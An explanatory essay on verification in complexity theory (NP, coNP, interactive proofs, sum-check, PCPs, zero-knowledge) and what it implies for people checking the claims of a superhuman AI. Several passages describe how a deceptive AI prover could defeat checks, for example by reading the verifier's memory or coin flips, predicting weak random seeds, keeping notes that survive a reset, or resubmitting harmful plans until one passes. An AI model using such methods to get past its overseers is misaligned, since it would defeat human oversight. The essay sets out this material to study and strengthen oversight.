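Complexity theorists study whole families of questions, because a program could simply store the answer to a single question. One family has a question for each polynomial map of degree at most seven, in any number of variables: does the map send two different points with whole-number coordinates of at most 100 digits to the same point? If the answer is yes, two such points are a certificate, since a computer can quickly calculate where the map sends each one. The limit on digits keeps the certificate short, because without it even the smallest pair might be too long to write down.

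*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time verifier V and a polynomial p such that, for every question q of length n,

the answer to q is yes if and only if V accepts (q, c) for some certificate c of length at most p(n).

In this definition both error rates are zero, and the prover may do any amount of work to find c.

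*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates this formal question from the looser idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify.

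Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking the answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this. Factoring is hard by every known method, but nobody has proved that it must be, and if P equals NP then a polynomial-time method exists. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, it would remain open even if mathematicians confirmed the faster algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 for a central NP problem.

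### coNP: when only a no answer has one

Eurasia Review describes a case in which people found an answer long before they proved that no other was better. On March 18, 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the table of distances could check that length by adding up the distances along the route, which would take about seven hours at one distance a second.

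To show that this was the shortest trip, researchers had to rule out every other one. There are 181,440 different round trips through ten places and about 60 quadrillion through twenty, so nobody could go through the Swedish trips one at a time. By June 2003 the researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, which was 69 units less than the length of the trip they had. They closed that gap on May 20, 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work on a single processor, with no change to the route Helsgaun had found.

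The class *coNP* contains the problems for which every *no* answer has a short certificate. "Is every round trip longer than 855,596 units?" belongs to such a problem, because a single trip of that length or less would prove that the answer is no. Showing one trip cannot prove a yes answer. It is also an open question whether every yes answer to a coNP problem has a short certificate of some other kind, and most experts expect that some do not.

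| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sudoku have a solution? | The completed grid | An argument that every way of filling it fails |
| Does this map send two points to one place? | The two points | A proof that it keeps all points apart |
| Is there a round trip within this distance? | The trip | A proof that every trip is longer |
| Does this plan have a harmful effect? | The effect, and how the plan causes it | An argument that covers everything the plan could cause |

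In each row, one example is enough to prove a yes, while a no has to cover every possibility. A no can still be easy to prove. If a sudoku starts with two fives in the same row, anyone can see that it has no solution. The claim that Alpöge's determinant is −2 everywhere covers infinitely many points, but a few lines of algebra prove it. However, a universal claim isn't guaranteed to have a short proof, even when it is true.

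People who want to use an AI system's plan usually want to establish the "no" in the last row. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, points out that even when a plan contains no hidden message, seeing the plan doesn't make that easy to verify. The commenter adds that it may be harder still to check whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world. The danger of those actions depends on what comes next, much as whether a chess sacrifice works depends on every possible reply.

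A bound can sometimes take the place of a complete answer. In June 2003 nobody knew whether Helsgaun's trip was the shortest, but a known bound showed that no other trip could be shorter by as much as 0.01%. Eurasia Review recommends that route-planning software report such a bound, or state that it has none. For a plan, the equivalent would be a limit on the damage. If an AI agent can spend money only from a prepaid card with £50 on it, its purchases cannot cost the owner more than £50. We can know this without checking each purchase, because the card restricts what the agent can do. The card does not limit harm that costs no money.

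### Wentworth's halting program

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. He thinks the common belief that it is comes from problems in NP, whose answers are by definition easy to check. From these problems, he writes, people have learned only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

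His counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. If the checker outputs "halts", the program loops forever, and if it outputs "never halts", the program stops at once, so the checker is wrong either way.

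Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that P and NP are classes of problems, and that a problem can have many proof systems. Suppose that for some problem a method A finds a proof whenever one exists, and otherwise reports that none exists. One can then define a new proof system in which the certificate is blank and the verifier runs A. Checking a claim in the new system takes no more work than finding a proof did in the old one. So if people can choose the proof system, checking never has to be harder than finding. Her argument is correct, but it helps little with a superhuman AI, because if only the AI is powerful enough to run A, a person still can't check the claim.

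Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, gave a more practical reply. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the person can say "could you make it taller?" and get one of twelve inches. Likewise, if Christiano asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, he would send it back and ask for another. The verifier only has to recognize some good answers, and can reject the others without finding out whether they are good.

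Other people in the discussion pointed out that the prover could supply evidence along with the program. For example, the program might find the largest number that divides both 48 and 18. An ancient method replaces the pair with the smaller number and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller, and repeats this until the remainder is zero: (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6), (6, 0). The prover could add the note "the second number shrinks every time and never goes below zero", which proves that the method halts for every pair of positive whole numbers. A programmer may have to think hard to come up with such a note, but checking it is easy. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, studies this difference in general. Analysis means finding true statements about a program, while verification means checking statements that someone has supplied,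 and the paper gives a precise sense in which analysis is harder.

One commenter suggested the product of exactly two primes as a better example than halting. Anyone with two large primes can multiply them to make such a number, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has this form. As with halting, the difficulty comes from withholding the evidence. If whoever made the number also supplies the two primes, the check is easy, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime.

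### When the prover is trying to deceive

Wentworth replied to Christiano that the real difficulty is an adversary. Someone who wants to deceive a verifier will look for cases the verifier gets wrong, and asking again doesn't help a verifier who believes a bad answer is good. For example, he argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Likewise, reviewers find it easy to judge scientific papers only because nobody expects them to catch every mistake.

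Whether this objection succeeds depends on the check. One commenter proposed accepting only programs with no loops and no calls to themselves. In an ordinary programming language, such a program runs through its instructions once and stops, so even an adversary who knows the rule can't get an endless program past it. The rule could also allow loops that repeat a number of times fixed before they start, which is enough to sort a list or calculate a company's payroll. It would be less complete, because it would reject many programs that halt, but it would never accept one that runs forever. A person who accepts a program because it looks as if it will stop could make that mistake.

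Websites already use this approach. Another commenter notes that most of them don't let visitors write comments in HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a language with fewer features instead, which makes it much easier to keep comments harmless. The site gives up some attractive formatting but doesn't have to solve the harder problem of checking HTML.

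Asking again also carries a risk when the check is fallible. Suppose a reviewer has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting each harmful plan, independently each time, and an AI system submits harmful plans until one passes. The chance that one passes within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. With a limit of three attempts, it is about 3 per cent. A check that never accepts a false claim remains reliable however many times the prover tries.

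Christiano also argued that a security flaw in software may be extremely hard to find, but a claim to have found one is usually easy to verify, because the person making it can carry out the attack. People could therefore use AI systems to look for flaws in the work of other AI systems. Another participant objected that this never leads to the assurance people want, because fixing one flaw after another doesn't show that none remain. As before, there can be a short certificate that a flaw exists even when there is none that the software is free of flaws.

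Wentworth and Christiano then disagreed about how often people would fail to recognize a flaw even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth argued that most such cases would go unnoticed, so seeing few of them is very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that researchers can look for them where the truth eventually comes out. He had read some entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone showed them. This supports his view only for tricks by human programmers, and a superhuman system might write much better ones.

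### Cheap checking is enough

The reply to Yampolskiy doesn't depend on P and NP being different, though the two claims are sometimes confused. To rely on an answer without understanding how an AI system found it, a person only needs a sound check that is practical to carry out. How hard the answer was to find doesn't matter. A customer who adds up a restaurant bill does as much arithmetic as the waiter, but the check still protects her from a wrong total.

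If P and NP differ, certificates for NP problems are still easy to check, but in the worst cases some are too hard for any efficient algorithm to find, including one that a superhuman AI runs. If P and NP are equal and somebody discovers a fast method, people could find many of the certificates themselves. They could also check more claims than before, because a method that correctly answers yes or no to every NP problem also settles the opposite questions, which are the coNP ones. If the method runs in polynomial time but is still too slow to use, the discovery would change almost nothing in practice. In all of these cases, anyone can still confirm in three lines that (1, −1, 5) goes to (0, 2, 0).

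People have no reason to rely on an AI system if they can easily find a good route or a proof themselves. But the difficulty of finding an answer doesn't make a claim without a certificate any easier to judge.

Yampolskiy's position would be stronger if he could show that the decisions that matter most for safety have no certificate that people or their computers could check. He has some support, because many safety claims are universal and a true universal claim may have no short proof. But a long proof can sometimes still be checked, because a verifier who can question the prover may need to read only a small part of the evidence.

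## How can a weak checker test the claims of a far stronger machine?

A certificate is a fixed document, so whoever writes it must answer every possible doubt in advance. Two 1985 papers proposed letting the verifier ask questions instead. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, compared a certificate to a proof "written down in a book" and its own method to one "explained in class", where listeners can interrupt. László Babai independently introduced a similar method. In both, a polynomial-time verifier may toss coins, and the prover may have unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff pointed out that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or even know what it is, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses.

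### Telling two networks apart

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Suppose the points are six people, each with exactly two friends, and the lines join friends. In graph G, the six people form a single ring, and in graph H, they form two separate groups of three. Both graphs have six lines, but no relabeling of the people turns one into the other, because a chain of friends connects everyone in G but not in H.

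A prover can show that two large graphs are the same except for their labels by giving the relabeling that matches them, which serves as a certificate. To show that two graphs differ, it could go through every relabeling and show that each one fails. A graph with six points has only 720 relabelings, but for 10,000 points, Aaronson notes, the list would not fit in the observable universe. He adds that nobody has proved that two different graphs always differ in some property that a verifier could check in polynomial time. Ordinary software can easily tell most pairs apart, so the following protocol matters more for its method than for its practical use.

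Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a powerful prover to show that G and H differ:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose G or H.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier started from.

If G and H differ, the prover can always work out the answer. If they are the same, the relabeled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, however intelligent it is. As in the cola test, it is right with probability 1/2 in each round and 1/2<sup>k</sup> in all k rounds.

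Goldwasser and her co-authors applied the same idea to a question about remainders. The squares of whole numbers not divisible by 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. To test the claim that 3 is not such a remainder, the verifier picks a random number r not divisible by 7 and sends the remainder of either r<sup>2</sup> or 3r<sup>2</sup>. The first is always 1, 2 or 4 and the second is always 3, 5 or 6, so an honest prover can tell which one the verifier chose. If a dishonest prover made the same claim about 2, the verifier would send the remainder of r<sup>2</sup> or 2r<sup>2</sup>. Both are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, so the prover would have to guess. Anyone can list the possible remainders for 7, but nobody knows an efficient way to answer the question when 7 is replaced by a very large number whose prime factors are unknown.

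In both protocols, the prover only tells the verifier how the verifier's own coin landed, so a verifier that follows the rules learns nothing except that the claim is true (a property called zero knowledge). Both protocols also require the verifier to keep its coin flips secret from the prover. Aaronson points out that a prover who could watch the verifier would pass every round of the graph test, even with two identical graphs. The protocols therefore give no assurance about an AI system that can read the memory of the computer checking it.

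### Checking a count without counting

The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed in 1990, applies to far more problems. It lets a verifier check the total of a huge number of terms without adding them up.

Suppose a shop is planning who will work on Monday. Either Ann or Bob must be there to open up, and if Ann works, Cal must work too. Let x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> stand for "Ann works", "Bob works" and "Cal works". The rules are then

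(x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>) and (not x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>3</sub>).

There are eight possible rotas, and the prover claims that exactly four of them satisfy the rules.

The first step is to turn the rules into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The second rule forbids Ann from working without Cal, which is 1 − x<sub>1</sub>(1 − x<sub>3</sub>). Together the rules become the polynomial

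p(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>)(1 − x<sub>1</sub>(1 − x<sub>3</sub>)),

which equals 1 for every permitted rota and 0 for every other. The number of permitted rotas is the sum of p over all eight.

The polynomial also has a value when x<sub>1</sub> is 5, although "Ann works 5" means nothing. The verifier uses these meaningless values to catch lies. It does all its arithmetic modulo 101, so numbers that differ by a multiple of 101, such as −18 and 83, count as equal. Because 101 is prime, a polynomial of degree d in one variable is zero at no more than d of the 101 possible inputs, unless it is zero everywhere.

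In round 1, the prover replaces x<sub>1</sub> with a variable X and adds up p over the four choices for Bob and Cal, which gives the polynomial 2 + X − X<sup>2</sup>. Since Ann either works or doesn't, its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total, and they do: 2 + 2 = 4. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5, and calculates that the polynomial equals −18 there. The prover now has to show that the sum over Bob and Cal is −18 when x<sub>1</sub> = 5.

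In round 2, the prover leaves x<sub>2</sub> open and sends 12X − 15. Its values at 0 and 1 are −15 and −3, which add up to −18. The verifier picks 7, where the value is 69. In round 3, the prover sends −115X + 92, with values of 92 and −23, which add up to 69. The verifier picks 3, where the value is −253. No variables are left to sum over, so the verifier evaluates the original polynomial itself:

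p(5, 7, 3) = (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 5(1 − 3)) = (−23)(11) = −253.

The numbers match, and the verifier accepts. It has evaluated p once instead of eight times.

### Why a false count gets caught

Suppose the prover claims that five rotas satisfy the rules. It can't send the true polynomial in round 1, because that polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Instead it sends a false one, 2 + 3X − 2X<sup>2</sup>.

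| Step | Prover claims 4 | Prover claims 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 polynomial | 2 + X − X<sup>2</sup> | 2 + 3X − 2X<sup>2</sup> |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Value at challenge 5 | −18 | −33 |
| Round 2 polynomial | 12X − 15 | −3X − 15 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | −15 − 3 = −18 | −15 − 18 = −33 |
| Value at challenge 7 | 69 | −36 |
| Round 3 polynomial | −115X + 92 | −220X + 92 |
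| Values at 0 and 1 | 92 − 23 = 69 | 92 − 128 = −36 |
| Value at challenge 3 | −253 | −568 |
| The verifier's own value of p(5, 7, 3) | −253 | −253 |

The dishonest prover passes the test in every round, but each false polynomial commits it to another false value. At the end the verifier calculates −253, which does not equal −568 modulo 101, so it rejects the claim.

The prover escapes only if a false polynomial happens to agree with the true one at the verifier's random challenge. In round 1, the difference between them has degree at most 2, so they agree at no more than two of the 101 values. For the false polynomial in the table, these are 0 and 2. If the verifier had picked 2, both polynomials would have given 0, and the prover could have told the truth from then on. In rounds 2 and 3 the polynomials are straight lines, which agree at no more than one value. The total probability of escape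 is therefore at most

2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 4/101,

or just under 4 per cent. In general, according to Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, the soundness error is at most the sum of the degrees in the separate variables, divided by the number of values the verifier can choose from.

The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Modulo 101, a polynomial of degree 100 can take any values, so the prover could send one that matches the true polynomial everywhere except at X = 0, where it is 1 higher. The values at 0 and 1 would then add up to 5, and the lie would succeed for 100 of the 101 challenges. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof that the protocol is sound when the verifier enforces the degree limit. The paper uses a simpler and looser bound on the chance that a lie succeeds, which is the number of variables times the degree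 of the whole polynomial, divided by the size of the field. Here that gives 12/101.

A larger prime makes the check much more reliable and adds little work. With 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, a cheating prover would go undetected with probability at most 4/(2<sup>61</sup> − 1), or about 1 in 576 quadrillion, and the verifier would only have to handle 19-digit numbers. The prime must also exceed the largest possible count, because a prover working modulo 101 could pass off a count of 105 as 4.

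A shop with a hundred employees would have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible rotas. The verifier would need a hundred rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, which is easy for a computer. It could use the same method to check a claim that no rota satisfies the rules, with a count of zero. Such a coNP claim may have no short certificate, so a conversation can replace a written proof that might be far too long to read. But the prover may still have to add up 10<sup>30</sup> terms, which no existing computer could do.

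### Secret coins and surprise questions

The sum-check verifier does not have to hide anything, but it must send each round's random number only after the prover has committed itself to a polynomial. If the prover knew beforehand that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 2 − 23X + 24X<sup>2</sup>. The values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to the false count of 5. The value at X = 5 is 487, which equals the true value, −18, modulo 101. The prover could then answer every later round honestly, and the verifier would accept the false count.

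In Babai's version of interactive proofs, the prover sees every coin toss as it happens, as in the sum-check protocol. Shafi Goldwasser and her co-authors believed that their version, with private coins, was strictly more powerful. Condon reports in *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* that Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that the two versions can check exactly the same problems when the verifier runs in polynomial time. But a protocol designed for private coins, such as the graph test, still has to keep them secret.

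### Perfect play

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and coNP, because a program can try possible certificates one after another and reuse the same memory. Adi Shamir extended the sum-check method in 1990 to show that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. The class of problems with such proofs is called *IP*. A program with polynomial memory can solve anything in IP, so the two classes are the same. The proof that IP = PSPACE doesn't depend on unproven assumptions.

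Working out perfect play in many board games is a problem in PSPACE. White can force a win if White has some move such that, for every reply by Black, White has some move, and so on until White has won. Shamir's method turns this condition into arithmetic too. If the two options in a choice have the values a and b, "some option works" becomes a + b − ab and "every option works" becomes ab. Each multiplication can double the degree of the polynomial, so the protocol must also keep the degrees low enough for the verifier to read what the prover sends.

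Aaronson lists Reversi, Connect Four and Hex, played on boards of any size, among the games in PSPACE. Chess on boards of any size is also in PSPACE if the number of moves has a polynomial limit. Without that limit, it is one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and most experts believe that such problems lie outside PSPACE. If they are right, no single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of who wins on every board when chess is played without a move limit.

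This is the theorem behind Aaronson's fable of the man who claims he can't lose with White. The crowd could feasibly do its part, but the man would need to know exact sums over an enormous number of possible games. Today's chess engines play far better than any person but could not compute these sums. The theorem guarantees that a false claim fails, but a superhuman AI might be right about a position and still fail the test because it can't compute the sums.

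### Several provers, or a few bits of a long proof

In a *multi-prover* interactive proof, the verifier questions two or more provers who can't communicate during the protocol, much as a detective questions suspects in separate cells and compares their answers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but none knows what the verifier asks the others. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that a polynomial-time verifier can check a yes answer to any problem in *NEXP*, the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The theorem is known as MIP = NEXP. Two copies of an AI model could serve as the provers, but only if the verifier could be sure that no message passed between them.

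Provers can coordinate without sending messages if they share entangled quantum particles, whose measurement results can be correlated in ways that no shared plan could reproduce. Aaronson notes that entanglement lets dishonest provers defeat some multi-prover protocols. It can also help a verifier check more, because the verifier can require correlations that only certain quantum strategies produce. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen announced a proof that a polynomial-time verifier with entangled provers can check any true claim that a program halts. Their theorem is called MIP* = RE, where *RE* is the class of problems whose yes answers a program can confirm if it runs for long enough. The provers need unlimited computing power and may need an enormous amount of entanglement. The theorem doesn't give a way to check every true claim that a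 program runs forever.

The *PCP theorem* shows that anyone who has an ordinary formal proof can convert it in polynomial time into a "probabilistically checkable proof" (PCP), which a verifier can judge by reading a few randomly chosen bits (10 or 20, according to Aaronson). Reading a few steps of an ordinary proof would be nearly useless, because if one step in a million is wrong, a verifier who reads twenty at random has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. The PCP format adds redundancy, so that a proof of a false statement must contain errors in many places. The guarantee assumes that the whole proof is fixed before the verifier chooses which bits to read, since a prover who made up each bit on request could fit its answers to the questions.

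### Provers that could exist

In a *doubly-efficient* proof, the honest prover also does a feasible amount of work. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler 2023) introduces the power of randomness with a proof of this kind, Rūsiņš Freivalds's check for the multiplication of matrices, or square tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives C. Computing this product by the usual method takes 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications. The verifier instead picks a column v of 10,000 random zeros and ones, multiplies B by v and then A by the result, and compares the answer with C times v. This takes 300 million multiplications. A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2, so twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting it to about one in a million, with less than a hundredth of the work of multiplying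 A and B.

Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a method for a much larger class of computations. It treats a computation as layers of simple additions and multiplications, each layer using results from the one before. The prover first makes a claim about the final output. A sum-check turns this into a claim about the previous layer, and this repeats until only a claim about the original input is left, which the verifier can check for itself. *The Round Complexity of Proofs in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (2024) describes the interaction in such a proof as many separate runs of the sum-check protocol.

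For example, a computation with 20 layers of a million operations each has 20 million operations. It takes about 20 binary digits to identify one operation in a layer, and each operation has two inputs, so the sum-check for one layer has about 40 rounds. The 20 layers together take about 800 short rounds. This assumes that the connections between layers follow a regular pattern that the verifier can calculate quickly. The saving disappears if the same 20 million operations have to happen one after another, because each operation is then its own layer.

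A proof of this kind shows that a given program produced a given output. If the program is a neural network that recommends a medical treatment, the proof shows that nobody altered the recommendation, but the network could still be wrong. To show that the treatment works, the prover would need a specification of what "works" means.

### Proofs that rely on codes

*Succinct arguments* are short proofs with a weaker kind of soundness. Convincing arguments for false claims exist, but finding one should take more computing power than any prover has. *How to Avoid Debate* calls this computational soundness. The stronger kind, statistical soundness, holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

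One way to build such an argument starts from a probabilistically checkable proof that is too long to send. The prover uses a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and sends the verifier a 256-bit fingerprint of the whole proof. The verifier then picks a few positions at random, and the prover reveals the bits there along with evidence that they match the fingerprint. The prover would need two versions of the proof with the same fingerprint to change it after seeing the chosen positions. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible proofs than fingerprints. The best general method of finding one takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. But a particular hash function may have a weakness that makes finding a pair much easier.

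The prover can also replace the conversation by calculating each challenge itself, applying a hash function to its messages so far. Anyone can later confirm that it did so. But the prover can now cheat in private by trying one false message after another until the hash function produces a challenge that fails to expose it. With the sum-check protocol modulo 101, a prover could expect this to work after a few dozen attempts. The soundness error therefore has to be so small that even billions of attempts would almost certainly fail.

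Thaler writes that with straightforward implementations of the early theory, the prover would have needed trillions of years even for very short computations, but that the computation required has fallen dramatically over the past decade or so. Public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, now use succinct arguments, although producing one still takes a fair amount of computation.

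Relying on codes is a serious weakness when the prover is a superhuman AI, because such a system might be good at finding new ways to break them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have recently produced results that challenge the assumptions behind these codes. The results are still under review. If they are correct, they refute a widely used conjecture about how long a central NP problem must take to solve, and they lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which many succinct arguments use. Such discoveries don't affect a sum-check verifier that chooses its own challenges, because the limit on how often two different polynomials agree doesn't depend on what the prover knows.

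Guan and colleagues propose a replacement for the fingerprint. If the verifier controls the computer running the AI model, it can save the model's state just after the model has worked out its long proof. The verifier asks for one bit of the proof, restores the saved state, and asks for the next. The model can't tailor its answers to one another because it has no record of the other questions. When the researchers converted an existing succinct argument to this method, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. The method relies on an assumption about control of the machine instead of one about codes, so it fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

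### A checker with almost no memory

Yampolskiy compares people facing a superintelligence to the weaker machines in the hierarchy of automata. In *Finite state verifiers I*, Dwork and Stockmeyer (1992) studied a verifier near the bottom of that hierarchy, a finite automaton that can move back and forth over its input, toss coins and question a prover.

Condon describes a simple example. A palindrome is a word that reads the same backwards, such as "level". A finite automaton can't recognize palindromes of every length, even if it can toss coins. With a prover, it proceeds as follows:

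1. The automaton tosses a coin and keeps the result secret.
2. The prover sends the word, one letter at a time.
3. After heads, the automaton compares these letters with its input from left to right, and after tails, from right to left.
4. It rejects if any letter differs.

If the input is "level", an honest prover passes every time. If the input is "lever", the automaton checks for "lever" after heads and "revel" after tails. The prover's message can match at most one of these, so the automaton catches the prover with probability at least 1/2 in each round. If the number of rounds is fixed, the automaton only has to store the round, the coin flip and its place in the procedure, even if the word has a billion letters.

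The coin toss has to stay secret, because a prover who could see it would send "lever" after heads and "revel" after tails, and would pass every round. Dwork and Stockmeyer proved that no finite-state verifier can check palindromes under any protocol in which the prover sees all the coin tosses.

Finite-state verifiers with private coins can check every problem that a computer can solve in 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, where n is the length of the input and c is any constant. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. Lipton (1989) showed in *Recursively Enumerable Languages Have Finite State Interactive Proofs* that such verifiers can even accept every problem in RE. Condon explains that this requires a weaker kind of soundness, in which the verifier is unlikely to accept a false claim but the prover may be able to keep the verifier running forever.

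These theorems undermine the comparison with weaker automata, but they don't promise a practical check. Condon notes that a finite-state verifier may need a number of steps that is doubly exponential in the length of the input. For ten symbols, 2 to the power 2<sup>10</sup> is already about 10<sup>308</sup>. *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers* (Gezer and Say, 2025) proves a more modest result with a better running time. A finite-state verifier with a fixed number of private coins, and others that the prover can see, can check every problem in P in expected polynomial time. A dishonest prover can still trap the verifier in an endless loop, but the designer can make this as unlikely as desired.

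If a machine that cannot count the letters in a long word can check a claim about that word, there is little reason to think people are too weak to check any of a superintelligence's claims.

### Conditions for a reliable check

All of these protocols need an exact statement to check. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that the classical theorems assume a computation with a precise mathematical definition, which excludes one that consults an *oracle* such as human judgment or the web. Ordinary computer arithmetic can also be too inexact. Neural networks usually run on rounded decimals, and adding these in a different order can change the last digits, so an honest prover could fail an exact check. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues adapted the protocol to claims that a total is approximately right. Their version catches errors much more reliably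 when the prover's initial error is large compared with the verifier's tolerance.

The verifier also needs random choices that the prover can't predict, but many computers generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value. If the starting value is the number of seconds since midnight, there are only 86,400 possibilities. A prover could try them all, find the one that fits the first few challenges, and calculate the rest in advance. It could then prepare a false polynomial for a later round, like the one designed for the challenge 5. Physical sources of randomness avoid this weakness, but they help only if the prover can't read or tamper with the results.

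Finally, the verifier has to carry out its steps correctly. A person who makes one mistake in every hundred calculations would reject nearly every honest proof that takes a thousand calculations to check. A short program can do the arithmetic far more reliably, but a small error in the program may be hard to notice. A sum-check program that did not limit the degree of the polynomials would still accept every honest proof, so testing it with honest provers would not reveal the error. A dishonest prover could convince it that five rotas satisfy the shop's rules, with probability at least 100/101.

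## Can people rely on a proof that nobody understands?

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, who devised the test for telling two networks apart, also found a way to prove any claim that has a short certificate while revealing only that the claim is true. Such a *zero-knowledge proof* can convince the verifier without showing why the claim is true. Mathematicians were in a similar position in late 2026, even though AI systems had published their proofs in full. Computers had checked the proofs, but nobody could yet follow the longest ones.

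### Convincing someone without showing them anything

Suppose a graph has 100 lines, or edges. A prover claims to have colored its points red, green and blue so that no edge joins two points of the same color. The coloring would be a certificate, but the prover wants to keep it secret. The two sides can proceed as follows:

1. The prover swaps the three colors around at random, so that every red point might become blue and every blue point green. It then locks each point's new color in a separate box.
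2. The verifier picks one of the 100 edges at random.
3. The prover opens the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier rejects the claim unless the boxes contain two different colors.

They repeat this many times, with a fresh swap and fresh boxes each round. An honest prover always passes. If no valid coloring exists, at least one edge fails the test no matter how the prover fills the boxes, and the verifier picks that edge with probability at least 1/100. A cheating prover survives one round with probability at most 0.99, and 1,000 rounds with probability at most 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004.

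The verifier sees only two different colors in each round. The random swap makes all six possible pairs equally likely, so the verifier could have produced the same results by rolling a die. Without the swap, the verifier could piece the coloring together edge by edge. On a computer, codes replace the boxes, so the coloring stays secret only if the verifier can't break them.

Computer scientists can translate any claim in NP into a claim about coloring some graph with three colors. "This theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines" is a claim in NP, with the proof as its certificate. A mathematician could therefore convince a colleague that she had proved a famous conjecture without showing any line of the proof. The graph would be enormous, and she would need about ten rounds per edge to reach the same error rate.

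But she would have convinced only that colleague. A stranger who read the record of all the rounds couldn't tell whether the two had agreed on the edges beforehand.

### The argument over the four-color theorem

Philosophers began to argue about proofs that nobody can follow after computers helped to prove the four-color theorem. The theorem states that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring countries must have different colors. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof short enough for anyone in the field to read, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed that none of these could appear in a smallest map that needs five colors. The computer check took more than a thousand hours,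 and nobody could repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is correct. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem, so he concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the meaning of "proof" to allow a kind of experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a colleague named Simon so much that they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

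Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether they have a proof, and is not part of what makes something a proof. If so, mathematicians had found a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always depended on calculations, and that trusting a calculation means trusting whoever or whatever carried it out. In 1998, Tyler Burge compared relying on a computer with relying on memory. Nobody can hold a hundred-page proof in mind at once, so when its author reaches page 90, even she has to trust that she checked page 3 properly.

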